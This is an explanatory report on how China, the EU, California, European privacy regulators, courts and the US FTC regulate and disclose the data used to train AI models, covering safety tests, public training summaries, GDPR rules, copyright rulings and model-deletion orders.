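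The assessment also tests the finished model's behaviour. At least 90 per cent of its answers to 1,000 test questions must be free of the listed risks. It must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. The sample it should answer must include questions about China's political system and history, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse every political question.

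One clause comes close to regulating the training objective. During training, providers must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main indicators of quality. The standard suggests doing this by fine-tuning on safety labels. Since "safety" includes the political risks, the clause affects what the model is trained to produce as well as the data it is trained on.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counted 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), from the news service MLex, put the total at 748 at the end of 2025. Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a simpler local registration by the notice's October date. The new filings included one human-like service, a type for which China introduced separate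 measures in 2026. The notice reports only completed filings, not refusals, so it does not show how often the data tests stop a service.

### Inspection and penalties

Regulators can also examine a service after launch. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires the provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and to give inspectors the technical and data support they need. A provider that finds unlawful output must stop it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it.

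The Measures refer to the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and set no fines of their own. Where those laws provide no penalty, authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to fix the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, authorities can order it to suspend the service. Criminal law applies to the gravest cases.

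Chinese authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million unlawful items in the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). These totals are not specific to training data. In its introduction to the services standard, CSET doubted whether China could enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

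### The effect on models' answers

Chinese chatbots commonly refuse or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The data limits may contribute to this, but they are probably not the main cause. A model that refuses a question has usually learned to recognise the subject, which suggests fine-tuning. If filtering had removed the subject from its training data, its answers would more likely be uninformed, invented or one-sided.

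The services standard also requires providers to screen user input with keywords, classifiers or similar tools, and to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited content. A tester who sees a refusal in an app therefore can't tell whether it came from the model or the screening. Running a model's published weights outside the app removes the screening, but doesn't separate the effects of data filtering from those of fine-tuning. To do that, a researcher would need to train two models on the same text, one with the filter and one without, and then fine-tune them identically. Even at Olmo's modest scale, that would cost several million dollars.

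### Measurement and censorship

The best argument for the Chinese approach is that a company can check whether it has complied, unlike under Article 10. An outside assessor can draw another 4,000 items and repeat the test. As CSET acknowledged when it introduced TC260-003, regulators elsewhere are also concerned about many of the listed risks, including discrimination, privacy violations and copyright infringement.

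Critics object most to the political categories, which turn a quality test into a means of censorship. Removing criticism of the government from training data can leave a model with less information about the country, and users cannot see what is missing. A company also risks more by leaving in a prohibited article than by deleting a lawful one, which the data tests do not penalise, so it will tend to filter too much. The limit on refusals offers some protection, but a model can answer a question about history and still give only the official account.

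The statistical method doesn't depend on the political list. A democratic government could apply it to medical records that a developer obtained without permission, for example. It would have to set the tolerance according to the harm, because 4 per cent may be acceptable for mildly inaccurate text but is far too high for images of child abuse. It would also need definitions clear enough for two inspectors to reach the same result on the same page, and several of the Chinese categories are not defined that clearly.

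## Public disclosure of training data in the EU and California

Companies that follow the EU's standard for high-risk systems, or China's limits on unlawful content, report on their training data to regulators. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) also require developers to publicly describe their training data, though outsiders can rarely check these descriptions.

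Article 53 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Providers must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and keep a confidential technical file that the EU's AI Office can request. Providers of open-source models are generally exempt from keeping the file, but not from the other two duties. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

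### The official form

Providers write the summary on a six-page form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The first part identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types of data and their overall size. For text, the provider ticks one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band would include both the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix and a dataset a thousandth of that size.

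The second part covers sources, with separate headings for public datasets, private datasets (including licensed ones), pages collected from the web, data from the provider's own users, and synthetic data, which other AI models have generated. In the third part, the provider explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

For web pages, the European Commission requires disclosure of the crawlers' names, the period of collection, a description of the content and a list of domains. A crawler is a program that downloads pages automatically, and it normally sends its name to each website it visits. The names may be the most useful entry on the form for many copyright holders, because a site owner who knows a crawler's name can search the server's logs to see which pages it downloaded, and can block it in future.

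The domain list has to include only the top 10 per cent of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken from each, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. For small and medium-sized firms the figure is 5 per cent, according to the news service PYMNTS, and for domains below the cut-off the Commission only makes a recommendation. Suppose a large developer crawls a million domains, and the amount it takes from each is inversely proportional to the domain's rank. The share of the content that comes from the top 100,000 is:

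$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100{,}000} 1/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} 1/k} \approx \frac{12.1}{14.4} \approx 0.84$$

The list would cover about 84 per cent of the content but omit 900,000 websites. A researcher who wants a rough idea of the training data would learn a lot from it, but an illustrator with a small portfolio site would probably not learn whether the site was used. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".

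### Copyright opt-outs

The copyright policy, unlike the summary, limits the data a company may use. EU law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, on works that the user can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Courts must decide how far this permission covers AI training. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. Website owners commonly opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

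An opt-out of this kind affects only later visits by a crawler. Blocking a crawler in 2026 does not remove pages from an archive compiled in 2020 or affect copies on other websites. Under the Act's preamble, the AI Office should also monitor whether providers meet these duties without checking the training data work by work. A provider could therefore have a satisfactory policy and still have trained on a book whose publisher had opted out.

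### Stating what a model is designed to optimise for

The public form has no entry for the training objective, but the confidential file does. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe the training process, their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Annex IV requires the same statement about high-risk systems. Both annexes therefore require providers to disclose objectives as well as data, but only authorities can demand to see this information, and neither annex forbids any objective.

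A useful entry would name the quantity that each stage of training raised or lowered. If a provider wrote only that it trained the model to predict the next token and then to give answers that people prefer, an inspector would learn almost nothing, because this is true of nearly every chatbot. For Olmo 3, a useful entry would list the prediction loss, the preference data, the rewards for matching known mathematical answers and for passing code tests, and the instructions given to the language model that scored open-ended chat.

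The companion chatbot company could describe its objective as "helpful and engaging conversation", or as the predicted probability that the user sends another message. Only the second would alert an inspector. The word "designed" makes the first easier to defend, because it can refer to what the company intended or to what its code calculated. If the reward comes from people's preferences, the company would also have to explain in the file who the raters were and what it told them to look for. Annex XI requires information on how the provider obtained and selected its data, which could reasonably include the raters' instructions.

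A scorer like Chai Research's, which only chose among finished replies, could go undocumented under both annexes. A provider could argue that it is not part of the model or its training and leave it out of an Annex XI file. Annex IV covers the whole system, but only if the system is high-risk, and an ordinary companion chatbot usually isn't. For models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, Annex XI also requires providers to describe fine-tuning and, where applicable, how the software components feed into each other, which would probably reveal such a scorer.

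### Grading the public summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, divided the official form into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave a contact. An evaluator scored each question 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted the score by importance. The averages produced two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade depended on whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade on whether readers could easily find and understand it.

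A second evaluator went over each assessment with the first, and they recorded no disagreements. Scoring separately would have tested the method better. The evaluators also had no access to the training data, so they could judge correctness only from public information.

In January 2026, the researchers found four summaries, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33.3 and 24.5 per cent. Its answer to a question about the use of public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

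Two of the researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. In August 2026, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gave the summaries an average grade of about C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Companies had published many more summaries, but the share of models with one had slipped from about 66 to 63 per cent. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, so the change may mean little.

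These are some of the December grades:

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
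| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Of the 64 graded summaries, only ten received B+ or better for both qualities. Most of those came from open developers such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face. But publishing a model's weights does not guarantee a good summary, as Phi-4's weights are public and its summary received the lowest grades on the list.

In August, the lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires a list of domains. Most providers reported using well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, so a site owner could not tell whether a particular page was included. Mistral and some other providers left out their crawlers' names. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, without saying whether it did. xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention removing child sexual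 abuse material.

The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google used a single document for a family of models, even where their training differed. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be lawful if Sol is a modified version of Luna. In December the lab still listed Sol's summary as missing. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published theirs.

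### Why the largest companies disclose so little

Companies mainly object that their training data is a trade secret. In its lawsuit against California, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Developers fear that a rival who knew how they selected, combined and processed their data could copy their methods.

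This argument is stronger for some entries than for others. A supplier of rare medical records could be a real secret. But any large crawler will find the most popular websites without help, and a domain list does not include the filters and proportions that the Olmo team worked so hard to find. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European policy group, argues that all the leading companies pre-train on much the same public material, and that proper summaries would mainly make this obvious. Nobody outside the companies can confirm that while the domain lists are missing.

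Legal risk is probably another reason. If a company names a website as a source of training data, the site's owner learns whom to sue. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that developers became more secretive partly to avoid liability. They also suspect that the largest companies took advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. During that year, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv they were working to understand the requirements.

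Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small open-source teams completed the form, so a wealthy laboratory should be able to as well. That answers any complaint about the workload but not the complaint about secrecy, because a team that plans to publish its data anyway gives up nothing by describing it. The grading can also favour developers with little to explain. Bria AI, which makes image models, reported training only on licensed data. The form requires relatively little detail about such data, and Bria's summary received a B+ and an A in the original study.

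### The AI Office's first requests

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office could now enforce the duties on documentation, copyright policies and summaries. The office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because employees may know which datasets a summary leaves out.

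Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler considered them less simple than the title suggested. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. She said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

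A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described two strands of requests, one on safety and security and one that "focuses more on copyright and transparency issues". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that most requests went to firms not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission has not disclosed whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. A company with a poor training data summary may therefore have avoided the first round if it was already in informal contact with the office.

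If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine. It can also fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. The maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The Commission can also order a provider to comply, restrict a model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Before ordering any of this, it will usually talk to the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. A recall over a missing domain list seems very unlikely, since Regnier mentioned recalls in September as a measure for extreme cases, when asked about safety incidents.

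The Commission had not announced any fine over a training summary by early December, but it had started to prepare the procedure for fines. In *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, Rijo (2026) describes draft rules from October that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies could see the case file only through outside advisers.

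Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but these concerned safety incidents. An open letter in the same month urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including how much computing power they use. The summaries are also hard to verify. The Act gives national authorities an express right to the datasets of high-risk systems, but for evidence about a general-purpose model's data, the AI Office must rely mainly on requests for documents and information. It is also short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

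### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public to post documentation about its training data on their own website. Generative AI produces text, images and similar content, and the law applies whether or not a model can do many kinds of task. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

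The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve items. Several resemble items in the EU form, such as the sources or owners of the data, its size, the collection period and any use of synthetic data. California also requires developers to disclose whether the data includes personal information or material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether they bought or licensed the data, and when they first used it. They do not have to name crawlers or list domains.

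California's law requires developers to describe the types of labels in any labelled dataset they train on, and its definition of training includes fine-tuning. A developer that trained on data like Chai's would have to state publicly that it labelled conversations by how many more messages the user sent, and a reader could guess the training objective from that. The EU form doesn't require developers to describe labels, and the statement of the objective under Annex XI is confidential.

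The first summaries were much less specific. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Both companies addressed all twelve items, but neither named a dataset or a source. They used categories such as publicly available information, data from partners and data from users, and acknowledged that the data might include copyrighted works and personal information. Because the law does not define "high-level", PYMNTS expected these first filings to become the standard for other developers.

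AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. According to a legislative analysis, it would likely be enforced through California's general law against unfair competition. The state would have to bring a case and persuade a judge that a summary was inadequate, whereas an EU official can write to the company first.

### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague for a company to know what to publish.

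On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Loring (2026), a lawyer, stresses that the judge did not rule that the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard the arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The lower court has paused the case in the meantime, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

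The judges must decide how strictly to review the law. xAI wants them to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. California compares the summaries to factual information about a product, which would call for a more relaxed test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the relaxed test and argues that the law helps users without unduly burdening xAI. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where a power to demand such information would end.

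In defending the law, California's lawyers argue that it requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. This argument may well win the case, but the state would then find it difficult to tell a company that its description was too general. xAI claims that even a partial account of its sources would help rivals, although it has already posted a summary that lists broad groups such as public internet data.

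### Whether disclosure changes what companies train on

So far there is little evidence that public disclosure changes what data developers train on. No study seems to have compared a developer's training data before and after either law, and the largest companies' summaries are too vague to allow such a comparison. The good grades are not evidence of an effect either, because a developer such as Bria may have chosen licensed data for reasons unrelated to the laws.

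A company normally publishes its summary when it releases the model, after most of the training is over. The summary can influence the next model only if someone acts on it. A publisher might block a crawler or go to court, or a privacy authority might open an investigation. They need the name of a crawler, website or dataset to do this, and companies have most often left those details out. Preparing the summary could also make a company examine its own data more carefully, but outsiders would not see this.

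The EU form requires more detail about crawled websites than about licensed data. This could have the unwelcome effect of leading a company that does not want to name websites to buy similar material from a data broker and describe it in general terms. The company would at least pay for the material, though the money might not reach the people who made it. There is no sign yet that companies are doing this.

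The duty to respect opt-outs seems more likely to change the data, because it rules some material out. Researchers could test this by checking whether websites that opt out disappear from the domain lists of later models. They would need those lists to do so, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find any in August.

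## Personal data, copyright and orders to delete models

Unlike the disclosure laws in the EU and California, privacy and copyright law can prohibit the use of particular data. Courts and regulators applying privacy and copyright law must also decide what should happen to a finished model when its developer had no right to use some of the training data. In a few American cases, the regulator required the company to destroy the model.

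### The legal basis for training on personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including what people have posted in public. A company that uses such information needs one of six legal bases, such as consent. A developer that collects billions of web pages cannot ask everyone named on them for consent, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to pass a three-step test.

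The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how they should apply the test to AI models. Suppose a company wants to train a customer-service chatbot on posts from a public photography forum. The company's interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, but "improving AI" would probably be too vague.

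The second step is necessity. The company fails this step if it could achieve its purpose just as well without personal data, or with less of it. For example, a company doesn't need the names and email addresses of people who asked how to clean a lens to train a chatbot to explain it, so it could replace them with invented ones.

Finally, the authority weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The outcome depends largely on what those people could reasonably expect. The authority would consider whether the posts were public, what privacy settings the forum offered, and whether the people know that their posts are online. A sentence about AI in the company's privacy policy is not enough to establish that expectation, and most forum users will never have seen the policy.

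A company that would otherwise fail this step can add safeguards. It could wait between collecting data and training on it so that people can object, let anyone opt out without giving a reason, or skip websites that refuse crawlers. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards. A company that passes must still respect the right to object, which it can override only on compelling grounds.

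A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to process special categories of data, such as data about health or religion. The permission to use such data for bias checks does not extend to ordinary training. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. On a strict reading of that ruling, one post about someone else's depression could make an entire web crawl unlawful.

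The EDPB has proposed a way round this in draft guidelines on web scraping. *Mind the gap*, a comparison of the EU and UK positions by the lawyer Jameson, lists four conditions under which a developer might keep sensitive data that it collected by accident. The processing must resemble that of a search engine, the collection must be unintentional, the developer must have had real difficulty knowing in advance that it would capture such data, and it must take measures to prevent the data from spreading. The comparison with search engines seems strained, because a search engine can drop a link within days, whereas a model may retain what it learned from a page long after the page has gone.

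### When a model itself contains personal data

The GDPR applies to a model itself only if the model contains personal data, so developers have a reason to argue that weights are only numbers. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule because people can sometimes recover personal details from a model's weights or answers. For instance, a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice is not anonymous.

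For other models, authorities have to judge how likely it is that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and how likely it is that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for it. Both probabilities must be "insignificant" for every person concerned, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

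The opinion does not define "insignificant" numerically. If a model learned from data about 100 million people, and the chance of extracting any one person's details was one in a million, about 100 people would be exposed on average. It is unclear whether an authority should call that model anonymous, since the risk to each person is tiny but the model would almost certainly reveal something about somebody.

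An authority may accept less evidence of anonymity for a model that only employees can use than for one whose weights anyone can download. A filter on a chatbot's answers reduces the risk from queries but not the risk from direct extraction. The authority should also ask how the developer tested the model. One common test is a membership inference attack, an attempt to work out whether a specific record was in the training data. A model that resists this attack may still be vulnerable to others. If the developer's documents do not support its claim that the model is anonymous, the authority can treat that as a breach of the GDPR's duty of accountability.

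The opinion also addresses models whose developers had no legal basis for the training. If such a model still contains personal data and the developer goes on to use it, the original breach counts against the developer when an authority assesses the later use. If a different company deploys the model, it must first make appropriate checks, and it cannot claim ignorance of a breach that a regulator or court has already found. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the earlier breach does not affect that operation.

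That last rule could benefit a developer that breaks the law during training and fixes the problem afterwards. An authority can still punish the unlawful training by fining the company or ordering it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, or even the model, if this is proportionate. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It adds that retraining may be a sufficient remedy.

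### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. In March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the ban led OpenAI within weeks to publish a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduce an age check.

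In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Its main finding about training was that OpenAI had not shown it had identified a legal basis before using personal data to train the models behind ChatGPT. It also found that OpenAI had told people too little about the use of their data, failed to verify users' ages, and failed to notify the authority of the breach. It ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign, but not to delete a model.

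The Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU office takes the lead on cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that office on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante formally opened its case.

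The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before that date. The court disagreed and held that, whatever the kind of breach, an authority must hand over a pending case if the company sets up its main office elsewhere before the final decision. Otherwise, a court would have to study the alleged breaches in detail to find out who was entitled to investigate them.

The court did not examine the other grounds of appeal. It never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The ruling therefore gives developers no guidance on training. Under the ruling, a company from outside the EU can also move an open case to another country by opening its main European office there before the first authority reaches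 a decision. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Italy's decision was the only final one that any European authority had adopted on the period when generative AI reached the public.

### Ireland and the United Kingdom

The one-stop shop makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the most important European privacy regulator for AI, because many large American technology companies have their EU base in Dublin. So far, it has achieved more through pressure than through penalties. In August 2024, it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. X agreed to stop this use permanently, and the case ended in September. The agreement prevented further use of the posts, but a model already trained on them could have retained some of what it learned. In April 2025, the regulator opened a formal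 inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok.

After similar talks, Meta agreed in June 2024 to pause its plans to train on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in Europe. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, steps to strip identifying details from the data, and filters on the output. A consumer group in Germany sought an injunction to stop it, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused. Unlike the court in Rome, the Cologne court considered the substance of the case, and it found on a preliminary view that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

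The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepted in 2024 that developers may rely on legitimate interests to scrape the web for training data. But the ICO also found "a serious lack of transparency" about that data (Almond, 2024, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*).

In 2025, the ICO set up a programme to supervise 11 AI developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose them for their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that ten of them had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused talks with the eleventh, xAI,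 after opening a formal investigation into Grok. That investigation was still under way.

The ten companies agreed to give clearer information, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assess their safeguards more rigorously. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products to explain why it processes their data at each stage of development. Apple agreed to add its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its written assessment of legitimate interests. Both changes are to documents, so it is hard to tell whether either company will train on less personal data.

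The ICO, which enforces UK data protection law, is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises. It has acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with that law and has raised the problem with the government. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the ICO's report also covers sensitive data and the possibility that models contain personal data, and the office is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

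### Proposed amendments to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. One new article would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and anyone could object to the use of their data without giving a reason. Since the EDPB already accepts legitimate interests as a basis for training, the unconditional right to object might be the larger change.

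A second proposal would help developers more by creating an exception for sensitive data that remains in a dataset or model despite reasonable efforts to avoid collecting it. A developer that found such data would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in the output or reaching other people. This would largely rule out orders to retrain a large model because of a few stray medical details.

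The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for a company that could not realistically identify the person, even if another company could. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper from October 2026 by Korff, an emeritus professor of international law. Korff welcomed the withdrawal of the new definition but warned that attempts to revive it were continuing. He believes that other amendments, then still under consideration, would weaken people's rights to information, to object and to an effective remedy.

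### Copyright and the source of the books

American copyright law has no general rule on text and data mining like the EU's, so most US cases depend on "fair use", an exception that courts apply case by case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company over books it had used to develop its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from online collections such as Library Genesis. Later, it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

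Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought. But he did not accept that it could download pirated books and keep them in a permanent library, whether or not it used them for training. How a developer obtained a book therefore mattered more than what its model learned from it. The authors did not claim that Claude had reproduced their work for users, so the ruling did not decide whether that would be lawful.

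The pirated library could have cost Anthropic far more than any fine under European privacy law. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest awards for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered, the total would be about $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work, and Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025.

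Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and any copies, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them as evidence. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The settlement covers only past conduct, gives no licence for future training, and does not protect the company from claims about what its models produce.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the developer in a case about training on books, *Kadrey v. Meta*. But he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books. In his view, Meta won because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of this. Neither judge's reasoning binds other courts, so developers cannot safely assume that all training on lawfully bought books is fair use.

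### Song lyrics inside the weights

GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised them. It treated the memorised lyrics as copies, even though they exist in the model only as a pattern across many weights.

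The Munich court accepted that the EU's exception for text and data mining can cover copies that a developer makes to prepare and analyse a dataset. It did not extend the exception to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because storing them there is not analysis. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the requests, responsible for the output. It ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and its answers, and OpenAI could appeal.

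A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights do not store them. The two decisions interpret different laws, and the evidence also differed. GEMA showed that the model in its case could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs nearly word for word.

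If a model contains a copy of a copyrighted work, a court might treat the model itself as an infringing copy. US law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and of the items used to make them. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of models and training sets that included its articles. A court would have much less reason to order a model destroyed if the developer's only wrong was how it acquired the data, as in *Bartz*.

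### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone furthest in ordering companies to destroy models. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders that make wrongdoers give up their profits.

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | It collected Facebook profile data through a deceptive personality quiz | The data, and any algorithm or equation that came even partly from it |
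| Everalbum | 2021 | It misled users of its photo storage app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data it had taken without consent, and face recognition models developed with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo | 2022 | Their weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The children's data and any algorithms derived from it |
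| Ring | 2023 | It let staff watch videos from home cameras and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and the models and algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The system's photos and videos, and any models or algorithms derived from them |
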